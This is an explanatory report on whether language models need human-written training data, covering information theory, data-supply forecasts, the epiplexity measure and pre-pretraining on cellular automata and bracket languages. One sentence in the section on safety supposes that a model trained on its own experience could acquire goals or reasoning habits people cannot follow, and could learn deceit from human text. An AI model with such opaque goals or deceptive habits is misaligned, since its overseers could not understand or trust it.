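# Does it matter to language models whether knowledge comes from humans?

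## Human-generated knowledge, other information and the hard cases between them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to continue sequences of symbols. Developers train it on trillions of words, most of which people wrote for other people in web pages, books, forum threads and program code. Researchers disagree about whether this human origin is important. Some consider it incidental, because any information that can be written as a sequence of symbols can serve as training data, and AI systems can produce knowledge of their own. Others argue that human writing supplies concepts and facts that would be difficult or impossible to get elsewhere, or that it keeps a model's reasoning close enough to human reasoning for people to follow.

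Much of the disagreement is about words. "Information", "knowledge", "human-generated" and "matters" each have more than one meaning, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

### How a language model learns

Language models read and predict tokens. In text, a token is usually a piece of a word, but it can also stand for a byte, a patch of an image or a command to another program. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "LLM" for models of code, images and tool commands as well as prose.

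Language models are first trained to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this across a huge corpus. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities pretrained two small models on ordinary documents, and neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question.

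Supervised fine-tuning repairs this by keeping the prediction task but switching to a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions with good answers. The PleIAs experiment used about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions, which added about 0.2% to the computing cost. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both forms of imitative learning, in which the model learns to reproduce existing examples.

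Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without worked examples. The model attempts a task, an automatic verifier such as a test suite or proof checker accepts or rejects the result, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. People still supply tasks, but the model can generate far more text from them than people wrote. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate that tens of millions of human-generated tokens led to trillions of model-generated ones in the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

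Those trillions are synthetic data, training data that a program or a model produced. The part that a language model wrote is called model-generated data. Experience data consists of records of a system's own actions and their results in a game, a program environment or the physical world, and it overlaps with model-generated data.

### Information and knowledge

In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, information is whatever reduces uncertainty. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries ten. What an observation Y reveals about a question X is the drop in average uncertainty about X for someone who learns Y:

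I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the average uncertainty beforehand, and H(X|Y) is what remains once Y is known. Pretraining fits this picture closely because it reduces the model's average surprise, in this sense, at the next token.

Unlike information in the technical sense, knowledge has to be true and have some support. For this report, it also has to be usable, meaning that it helps with something other than repeating it. Morris and colleagues (2025), whose result is described in *It's All Training*, trained models on uniformly random strings of bits and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Those bits are information, but they aren't knowledge of anything. Storing such information can also leave less room for knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), also cited there, found that mixing seven parts of junk into one part of useful text cut a model's capacity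 for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

Conversely, a true and well-supported sentence carries almost no information the ten-thousandth time it appears in a model's training data. *Why collect data?*, an online chapter about gathering data for public AI projects, credits institutions and communities with preventing such repetition on the web by giving people reasons to write something accurate or insightful. Without them, every page might repeat the same pleasantry about food.

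People who call human origin incidental rely on the technical sense of "information". A seismic recording and a novel are both sequences with regularities, and a model that gets better at predicting either has reduced its uncertainty. People who think human data is special are usually thinking of knowledge. A physics textbook is valuable to a learner because generations of people discarded false alternatives and worked out which quantities were worth measuring.

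Neither sense supports the conclusion by itself. A corpus of consistent falsehoods can be as predictable as a corpus of truths, so falling uncertainty does not prove knowledge. A sensor log may contain the evidence for a law of nature without any sentence that states it. Researchers have proposed a measure called epiplexity for how much of this structure a learner with limited computing power can extract. *Why collect data?* borrows a useful intermediate notion from Bayesian statistics, that a dataset is good to the extent that it carries bits of information about the hypotheses people care about. This notion still involves people, because someone has to choose the hypotheses.

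### What "human-generated" runs together

When a thermometer logs the temperature to a file every hour, nobody composes the numbers, but people devised the temperature scale, built the instrument, and chose where and how often to measure. It is unclear whether the log is human-generated, because the term combines four properties: who composed the content, whose concepts it uses, who selected it, and who checked it.

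| Case | Composed by | Concepts | Selected by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer log | An instrument | Human: scale and clock time | People who placed the sensor | Whoever calibrates it, if anyone |
| Genome sequence | Evolution; a machine reads it out | Human only in the notation | People who chose the organism | Software that compares repeated readings |
| Photograph | Light and a camera | Human in a caption, not in the pixels | The photographer | Often nobody |
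| Self-play games | A program | Human rules, possibly new strategy | The training procedure | The rules, which fix who won |
| Model's paraphrase of an encyclopedia article | A language model | Human | Encyclopedia editors and model developers | Editors for the source; software or nobody for the paraphrase |
| Machine-found proof of a human conjecture | A program | Human, possibly with new intermediate steps | Whoever posed the conjecture | A proof checker or mathematicians |
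| Human text edited by a model | People, then a model | Human | Whoever built the corpus | Often another model |

The genome is the case with the least human content. People chose the letters A, C, G and T, but the letters stand for chemically distinct bases whose order doesn't depend on anyone's ideas. Self-play is near the other extreme because people invented every rule of Go, yet a program that plays millions of games against itself may find strategies that no player had thought of. Proofs fall between these two cases. In 1996 a theorem-proving program by William McCune composed a proof that settled a conjecture in algebra, using the question and concepts that Herbert Robbins had supplied in the 1930s.

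The PleIAs group has produced encyclopedia paraphrases on a large scale. It started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list that Wikipedia's volunteers rank as vital, and used language models to turn about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model wrote nearly all of the resulting text, but the facts came from Wikipedia, and its volunteers and the developers chose the topics. The developers also decided that a fifth of the questions should call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

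They then trained a model with 600 million parameters on the result and compared it with two otherwise identical models, one of which was trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia itself. The model trained on generated text scored 16 to 17 points higher than both on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two were fine-tuned. So in this setting, the encyclopedia's value did not depend on humans having written the text. Neither I(X;Y) nor the worked reasoning explains the lead. When the group retrained the model without the reasoning, multiple-choice accuracy barely moved (41.8% against 42.2%), and only the open-ended score fell. The question-and-answer format and the many ways the generated text states each fact are more likely reasons. Some knowledge may also have leaked in from the generating models, which had themselves learned from large amounts of human text. The PleIAs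 models still lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

Text edited by models also blurs the first property. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had small models rewrite web documents. One rewrite deleted a stray chemical name that web scraping had inserted into a sentence about plant embryos. Another turned a statement about the origin of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question and answer. To keep the rewrites faithful, they used automatic measures of similarity and length, and a language model as a judge. They call the original text "organic" and explain this as meaning human, but their formal definition covers all web-sourced data available for pretraining, which can include text written by programs.

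Large corpora mix all these kinds of material. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's 10.6 trillion training tokens include raw code from public repositories, synthetic rewrites, code reviews and explanations, and derived material such as summaries and translations from one programming language to another. A single percentage of "human data" would not be an informative description of such a corpus.

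Some people in the language-data business emphasize whether text has been checked. Oxford Languages' *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data* distinguishes human-generated text from human-curated text. A Reddit comment is only human-generated, while a dictionary entry that a lexicographer has reviewed is human-curated. The paper's definition of curated data covers content that experts "created or reviewed", so a machine-written entry could qualify after review. The distinction is sound, though Oxford Languages has an interest in it because it sells curated data.

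It also shows why counting authors can mislead. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a possible obstacle to AI systems that improve AI software faster and faster. Developers today enrich internet text, pay experts for worked examples and build training environments in which a model has to replicate software that people made. The quality of all this training data comes from human work, and there is no human work above human level to draw on. When a model replicates software, it writes every attempt itself, but both the target and the standard of success come from people.

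The plain meaning of "human-generated data" best fits the first property, that people composed the content. Data that people only recorded, selected or caused to exist is not human-generated in this sense, even if it took a lot of human effort.

### Possible, affordable, safe

Saying that human data "matters" may mean that a model cannot learn certain things without it. This is close to true for some facts. A model can learn the wording of a private letter only from copies that people made, because computation cannot recover it. But a model could learn the boiling point of water on a mountain from thermometer readings.

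More often the claim is about efficiency. A system might in principle rediscover cookery, contract law and organic chemistry by trial and error, but reading about them is more efficient, by a margin nobody has measured. The DeepSeek-R1 figures suggest that a model can learn a lot from a little human data in areas where answers can be checked automatically. They leave open what a model could learn with no human data.

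The claim about safety is separate from both. Showing that a model can do without human data would not show that it should. A system could learn something efficiently from its own experience and end up with goals or habits of reasoning that people find hard to understand. Human texts also contain plenty of deceit, and a model might learn it from them.

### How much human text is left

These distinctions mattered little while developers had more text than they could train on. That has changed quickly as training sets have grown. Epoch AI lists GPT-3's training set in 2020 at about 370 billion datapoints and that of Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025 at 36 trillion. It gives the growth rate for language models' training sets as 3.7 times a year on the same page and 2.7 times a year in *AI in 2030*.

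The standard estimate of the supply comes from the same group. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At about 0.8 English words to the token, the central figure is some 240 trillion words. The full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) had first posted under the same title and later revised, builds the number up in steps:

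- Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and about four bytes to a token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion raw tokens.
- Between 10% and 40% of web text, once duplicates are gone, is good enough to train on.
- Training on the same text several times stretches what remains, by a factor of up to five.

Based on 2024 trends, they expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with 2028 as the median year. Many developers "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than would be optimal for the computing power spent, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. Overtraining by a factor of five moves the date to 2027, and a factor of 100 would have moved it to 2025. *AI in 2030* keeps the estimate of the stock's size at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens and concludes that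 the largest training runs could exhaust it before 2030.

A rough calculation supports this. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, training data would reach 300 trillion tokens around the middle of 2027 if it grew 2.7 times a year, and around the end of 2026 if it grew 3.7 times a year. But these dates assume the trend continues, and extrapolating from it has been unreliable before. In 2022, the group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast was wrong because carefully filtered web pages turned out to rival books and papers as training material, and because repeating data did less harm than expected.

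The estimate also doesn't strictly measure human text, because the main calculation counts pages regardless of who or what wrote them. Villalobos and colleagues explicitly exclude AI-generated text only in a cross-check based on the number of internet users. The estimate is limited to public text, which leaves out most of what people write. In 2024, the blog Educating Silicon independently estimated that there were 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text, compared with about 650 trillion in stored instant messages and 1,200 trillion in stored email. Law and privacy keep developers from using most of those messages and emails.

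Models may be able to learn more even from the public part. To imitate the coming shortage, Yu and Xiong limited models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters to a tenth of the text that would be optimal for their size. Adding faithful rewrites of the same documents yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the originals.

Developers who need more data than the public stock of human-written text have to use other sources. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio could enlarge that stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that people want. Synthetic text is another source. In early 2024, OpenAI's systems were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or tens of trillions a year. People composed little of the content in either source, so developers who use them have to find out which human contributions they can do without.

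## Does being encodable as tokens make information learnable?

The boldest argument for training models without human writing starts from the fact that anything digital can become tokens, and developers can train a sequence model on any tokens. On this view, human text is not special as training data, and developers used it first only because the web was full of it.

The first two steps are sound. Evo 2 predicts the next base in a strand of DNA much as a chatbot's base model predicts the next piece of a word. Scientists at Arc Institute and Nvidia built this "DNA language model" with collaborators at several universities, according to Arc's progress report, *Evo 2*. They trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

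Training on DNA also produced in-context learning, the ability to work out a rule from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's parameters. Some researchers had attributed this ability to special properties of human language. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues tested it in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) with 100 hidden rules, each of which turns one string of eight bits into another, for instance by reversing it or flipping every bit. They wrote the bits as two randomly chosen bases for Evo 2 and as two random digits for Qwen3, a family of ordinary language models. In both families, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled, though Evo 2 gained more from extra examples and Qwen3 gained more from extra parameters.

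Evo 2 did best at copying and local changes, while Qwen3 did better when the answer depended on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string. Given only one example, Evo 2 did far worse than a program that always guesses the most common output. Breslow and colleagues also had to remove all subject matter from the tasks so that a model with a four-letter alphabet could attempt them. The results therefore show that next-token prediction on DNA can teach a model to pick up abstract patterns, but they are not evidence that it teaches a model about subjects such as cooking or contract law.

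The argument fails at the step from "trainable" to "no special claim" because it shows only that data can be encoded as tokens, which doesn't make the data learnable or useful elsewhere. Suppose someone encrypts every book in a library with a strong cipher. The result is still a sequence of tokens, and anyone with the key can recover every word. But a model trained on it without the key learns nothing, because no practical learner can tell the text from random data. Data can also be learnable but of little use. A model could master the layout of one company's invoices, which is real structure, and be no better at anything else.

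### Structure and noise for a learner with limited time

Shannon's theory of information puts no limit on the reader's computing time. Neither does the related theory that measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Under that theory, the information in the encrypted library and the plain one differs by little more than the length of the cipher and its key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets a time limit and then divides the information in a dataset into structure and noise.

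They build on an old idea in statistics, that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest message. Imagine sending a dataset X in two parts. The sender first transmits a program P, which assigns a probability to every possible dataset. Then comes the dataset itself, in a code based on those probabilities, at a cost of log₂ 1/P(X) bits. P has to do its work within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises the average length of the whole message:

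|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E stands for the average over the datasets that the source might produce. Each part of the winning message then gives one of the two measures:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. The program includes a regularity only if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves in the rest of the message. For example, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to state is included if it saves 5,000 bits, but not if it saves only 500.

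Three sources show how the measures behave. Each produces a million bits:

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | A small constant |
| 010101… or 101010…, equally likely | 1 bit | A small constant | A small constant |
| A strong pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit random seed | At most 256 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | A small constant |

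For the coin tosses, the best program is a very short one that assigns every string the same probability. No other program can shorten the message on average, so nearly all of the message encodes the data. The alternating string also needs only a short program, which prints the pattern, plus one bit to specify whether it starts with 0 or 1.

The pseudorandom generator is the case that separates the new measure from the old ones. It is a fixed program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. A reader with unlimited time could try every seed, find the right one and predict the rest perfectly, which is why the Shannon entropy is so small. Finzi and colleagues prove that a reader limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) faces nearly the full n bits of randomness in an n-bit output:

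n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c

The epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant that does not depend on n and ε is the tiny advantage that the best fast test has in telling the output from true randomness. There is therefore almost nothing to learn. This assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, though modern cryptography depends on it. If they do exist, a deterministic program has in one sense created information, at least for readers who can't reverse its computation.

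Data with high epiplexity lies between these extremes. It has enough regularity to justify a long program, and no short program could capture that regularity in the time allowed. It is hard to prove that a source is like this. Finzi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This lower bound is far below what they measure in natural data, so the evidence that text and images have rich structure comes from measurement.

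### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so in practice the programs are trained neural networks. Simply counting the bits needed to store a network's parameters would exaggerate the structure, since a huge network trained on a little data has a great many parameters and has learned hardly anything. A cheaper and better estimate uses the loss, the model's surprise at each new piece of data. For each training item, it takes the loss just before the model trained on that item and subtracts the loss that the finished model has on the same item. The sum is the estimate:

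S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

Z_i is the i-th item, P_i is the model at that point in training, and P_M is the finished model. On a graph of loss against training data, the sum is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the area would be a triangle of 3 million bits. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On the alternating string the loss drops almost immediately, so the area is very small.

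The formula is based on the idea that the sum of the losses during training is the length of a message encoding both the data and the finished model. Subtracting the length of a message that encodes the data for someone who already has the model should leave the length of the model's own description. Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this is only a heuristic. First, both lengths are upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything. Second, the subtraction relies on an identity that holds when computing time is unlimited. The identity implies that a program of about the right length exists, but that program might take far longer to run than the time limit allows.

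The more rigorous method trains a "student" model on tokens drawn from a "teacher" model and adds up how far the two disagree at each step. It yields an explicit description of the student, with a known running time, but it is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the area method. The area under the curve is typically several times larger than the rigorous estimate, though the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order. The area method is therefore better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much structure any one of them contains.

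### Text, chess, images and video

Finzi and colleagues used the rigorous method to compare three kinds of data: web text, chess games from the site Lichess, and CIFAR-5M, a collection of tiny images. They split the text and games into single characters and turned each image into a sequence of 1,024 grey pixels. Their models had up to 160 million parameters, and computation was limited to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets. Text had the most structure, followed by chess and then images. The images carried the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random to the models, mostly the exact shade of each pixel.

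The paper gives the size of each dataset as 1 billion tokens in a figure caption but as 5 billion in the main text and appendix. The larger number fits the computing budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and testing takes two, so training and testing the largest model would take about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations with 5 billion tokens but only about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ with 1 billion, far below the budget.

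For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues relied on published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters N and of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

The other letters are constants fitted to each type of data, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. One can use such a formula to calculate the area under the loss curve without training a model. They did this for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, which is about the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. Language again had the most structure and images the least. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so alike.

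The size of the gap is easier to see in the limit of unlimited computing power, where the estimate for a dataset of K tokens becomes:

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × K^(1−β)

The paper's constants imply that a trillion tokens of language contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. The figure is 1 to 5 billion bits for raw images, depending on their resolution, and about 7.5 billion for video. Even for language, structure is only about 3% of the total. The constants come from separate studies from 2020 and 2022 whose results had to be made comparable, so the ranking is more reliable than the ratios.

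The comparison was not designed to test whether human data is easier to learn from. People composed both the text and the chess games, while a generative model made the CIFAR-5M images in imitation of photographs. A fairer test of human origin would include long symbolic sequences that nobody composed, such as DNA or chess games between programs. Rich structure does not require a human author, since some cellular automata, which are simple programs that update a row of cells by a fixed rule, also produce a good deal of it. Tokens are also not a natural unit of comparison, because one grey pixel and one letter are not equal amounts of anything.

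How people encode the data also matters, which is a problem for an argument that treats encoding as a formality. When images are first converted from pixels into a smaller set of learned symbols, the formula gives about 14 billion bits of structure instead of 1 to 5 billion. The order of the symbols can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats that contain the same information by Shannon's measure. One format listed the moves and then the final position, and the other put the position first. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, but predicting the moves from the position requires some grasp of how the game could have got there. With enough computing power, the position-first format yielded more structure, even though its tokens were harder to predict.

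### From structure to usefulness

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts from data, regardless of what that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that data will help with a given task. They trained the models from their chess experiment further on two new tasks, solving chess puzzles and judging which side is ahead. The position-first model was clearly better at judging positions but only matched the other model on the puzzles. Both tasks involved chess, and what a model learns from chess openings may not help at all with an unrelated task such as translation.

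Some evidence suggests that data with more structure is, on average, more useful for training. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model on each of five sources: scientific preprints, program code, general web pages, medical papers and Wikipedia. Sources with higher estimated epiplexity gave better average scores on seven tests of language and reasoning that the models had not trained for. The correlation was high (0.88), but it comes from only five points and just reaches the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). All five sources also consist mainly of text or code that people wrote, so the result helps in choosing among such sources but provides little evidence about how they compare with instrument data, such as seismograph readings.

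Using the measure to select data during training brought small gains. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% across ten tests, compared with 42.2% with no selection and 42.8% with a leading rival method. With 124 million parameters, the new method and the rival were nearly tied.

Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for producing data with high epiplexity, and trained a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the output. The copy's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from an unrewarded generator raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't come from rewarding epiplexity. When both models started from random parameters instead of GPT-2's, the generated data made practically no difference, so the method depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from web text.

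### Language as a dense record of the world

Defenders of human text can accept everything above about tokens and still argue that the structure in text comes from human work. People have spent thousands of years watching, handling and measuring the world, and they wrote down a small part of what they found, usually the part they thought worth passing on. "The lower road floods in spring" condenses years of observation into a few tokens. A camera by the road would need years of footage to support the same conclusion, and nearly all of its pixels would be irrelevant. On this view, a model trained on text gets much of its picture of the world with little work of its own, because people have already done the sampling and most of the compression. They also argue that if any recording of reality served as well, developers could collect random video, audio and radio signals, and would be unlikely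 to go to such lengths to obtain text.

Developers' choice to start with text is weak evidence that it contains more structure than video, because they had other good reasons to choose it. The text already existed, it is cheap to store, and customers want systems that answer in words. The epiplexity estimates are better evidence that language is dense in structure, but they don't show what that structure consists of. Much of what a model learns from text concerns spelling, grammar and style. Nobody has separated the 90 billion bits into knowledge of the world and knowledge of how people write.

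An obvious reply is that density only makes regularities easier to find. The world that people summarised is still there, and a system with enough sensors, time and computing power could find the same regularities for itself. In principle, this seems right for most of natural science. Finzi and colleagues go further, saying that with vastly more computing power, much simpler programs might account for natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics. But they add that the computation needed is probably beyond any observer that could physically exist.

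That addition weakens the reply considerably. Someone with enough resources could also read the encrypted library without the key. For anyone choosing training data, a large enough difference in the resources needed amounts in practice to a difference in kind. The reply is weaker still for facts that people created, such as what a word means or what a statute requires, because these depend on what people have said and agreed. A microphone could capture such facts only by recording people, so the data would again include human-composed content.

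But the argument from density also has a limit, because a summary leaves things out. For example, biologists still cannot predict the effects of many kinds of genetic change, as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* points out, so no written account of genomes is complete. If people have missed a regularity, a model has to find it in the bases themselves.

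## What language models gain from data with no human content

Some of what a model learns from text has little to do with what the text is about. For example, it learns that a name mentioned three pages ago is likely to come up again, and that an opening bracket needs a closing one. If a model could learn skills like these from data that nobody wrote, it might need less human writing. Researchers test this by training a model briefly on artificial sequences, a stage they call pre-pretraining, and then on ordinary text. They compare the result with a similar model that skipped the first stage.

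Some early versions included human content. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2020 study in which Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained small models on music as well as artificial languages. Later researchers mostly used formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets. In one language the brackets nest properly, as in ([{}]). In another, called Shuffle Dyck, every bracket has a partner but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}.

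After a warm-up on crossing brackets, a model with a billion parameters reached the same loss as one without the warm-up, using 33% fewer training tokens. Random strings made a smaller model worse than no warm-up, so the benefit depended on the pattern in the data. But people had chosen the bracket patterns because they resemble how words depend on each other in a sentence, so a stricter test needs data whose rules nobody chose.

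### Rules from random networks

Cellular automata can update a whole grid of cells as well as a single row. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, a person wrote the rule. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used neural networks with random parameters as the rules instead. Bloem had done something similar in 2025 by training models on the output of random networks of another type. The recipe for one training sequence has five steps:

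1. Fill a 12×12 grid at random with cells in one of ten states.
2. Create a small neural network with random parameters and leave it untrained. It takes in a cell and its eight neighbours and outputs the cell's next state, with a very small element of chance.
3. Apply the network to every cell at once, repeat this many times and record each grid.
4. Cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2×2 cells. Four cells with ten states each can form 10,000 patterns, and each pattern is one token.
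5. Compress the sequence with the common program gzip, and keep it only if the result is more than half the original size. This removes grids that freeze or repeat themselves.

Each grid takes up 38 tokens, including a marker at each end, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 grids. Every sequence has a new rule, so memorising old rules doesn't help. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the grids so far and apply it.

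Human data guided the choice of automata, although people wrote none of this content. Lee and colleagues tried several gzip thresholds and found that the least compressible automata helped most with web text, while simpler ones, with a gzip ratio of 30% to 40%, helped most with program code. These results roughly match how well web text and code themselves compress.

### The gains

Lee and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million automaton tokens. They then discarded the layers tied to the automaton's vocabulary and continued with between 4 and 98 billion tokens of web text, mathematics or code. The main measure was perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. Lower is better. These are the results for models with 1.6 billion parameters:

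| Warm-up data | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| General web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

Warming up on automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. On web text, the reduction was about 0.085 bits per token, out of roughly 3.9. In the largest run, with 3 billion parameters, the warmed-up model reached the final perplexity of the model without a warm-up 1.6 times as fast, even counting the warm-up.

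A warm-up on human text had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues then gave the text warm-up ten times as much data, 1.6 billion tokens, and let the model keep what it had learned about individual tokens. The model warmed up on automaton data still had 5% lower perplexity than the one warmed up on educational text.

Lee and colleagues' result shows that automata were a better warm-up than text in this setup, but not that automata teach more per token than people do. Someone with 1.6 billion extra tokens of text would normally just add them to the main training run. The comparison instead used text in a separate warm-up stage, with its own schedule of learning rates and a reset of the training program's running averages before the main stage. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that such a reset made the text model's final loss worse.

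The effects on benchmarks were smaller or harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, the score at four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score at one attempt was 15.4% without the warm-up and 15.0% with it. Some of the questions are multiple choice, so a model that varies its answers more could do better at four attempts without being better at picking the right one. On HumanEval, a test of programming, the warm-up gave no significant gain.

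### Which parts of the model carry the benefit

Language models of this type alternate attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. To find out which layers held the benefit, Lee and colleagues replaced some of the warmed-up parameters with random ones before the text stage. Replacing the attention layers hurt performance the most. On web text, the model did better when they replaced the MLPs.

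This makes sense if the warm-up teaches a model to look things up in its context. One known mechanism for this is the induction head. When a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier B, which helps the model predict that B will follow again. In random models, about 1% of heads pass the test for this attention pattern. After automaton training, 22 times as many passed, or roughly a fifth of all heads. Models also develop induction heads when they train on text, so training on automata first may have made these heads develop earlier.

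Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained smaller models on simple procedures such as sorting a list or removing duplicates from it. They found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers for pure code, but more of it came from the MLPs for natural language. The natural-language result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' and is puzzling, because many researchers think that MLPs store facts and these procedures contain none. The two teams used different artificial data and models, so "attention transfers" is probably too simple as a general rule.

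Studies have found that the order of tokens in the data matters. Jiang and colleagues tested small models on looking up one item among 30 pairs of symbols. Training the models on bracket sequences beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within those sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed the pattern, the benefit disappeared.

### Later tests

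Several groups have since tried to reproduce these gains, with mixed results. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, running each version three times with different random numbers. For the smallest models, it tested 48 combinations of human language, bracket language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The warm-up helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for six, and gave inconsistent results for the other 22. English benefited most, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, and most earlier work had used only English.

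The most serious challenge to the automaton study comes from Stern and colleagues. Using its published code, they first reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity for a model with 400 million parameters, compared with 8.6% in the original study. They then changed one setting, the spread of the random initial values in the model's embeddings, the table that represents each token as a list of numbers. This lowered the perplexity of the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warmed-up model with the same change was no better.

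Lee and colleagues had tested whether a better starting point could explain their result by giving new models random parameters with the same basic statistics as the warmed-up ones. Perplexity fell only from 17.83 to 17.77, while the real warm-up lowered it to 16.32. The replication suggests that this test missed an important setting. Stern and colleagues didn't look for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that automata are useless.

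Their other experiments did tune the warm-up, and they support the same conclusion. When the warm-up was added to a fixed amount of text, brackets and automata both helped a model that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but neither helped at a billion tokens. When the warm-up had to share a fixed computing budget with text, it never produced a lower loss on text than using the whole budget for text, even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and trained on them repeatedly.

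The benefit may show up in test scores rather than in loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models on ten tests of reading, science and common sense. At 3 billion parameters, a warm-up on automata added an average of 1.2 percentage points and crossing brackets added 1.3, while a warm-up on ordinary text added 0.2. The gain from brackets lasted through 100 billion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model also gained, though less. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run, and Stern and colleagues point out that they didn't vary the models' starting parameters.

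The models warmed up on brackets also became better at repeating a list from earlier in the text, but not reliably better at grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore think that the warm-up teaches long-range retrieval. The three kinds of data that helped all require a model to find a particular earlier position, whereas removing duplicates only requires it to remember which tokens it has seen. A warm-up on removing duplicates lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Yet it was among the most helpful tasks for Jiang and colleagues, so its effect depends on the setup.

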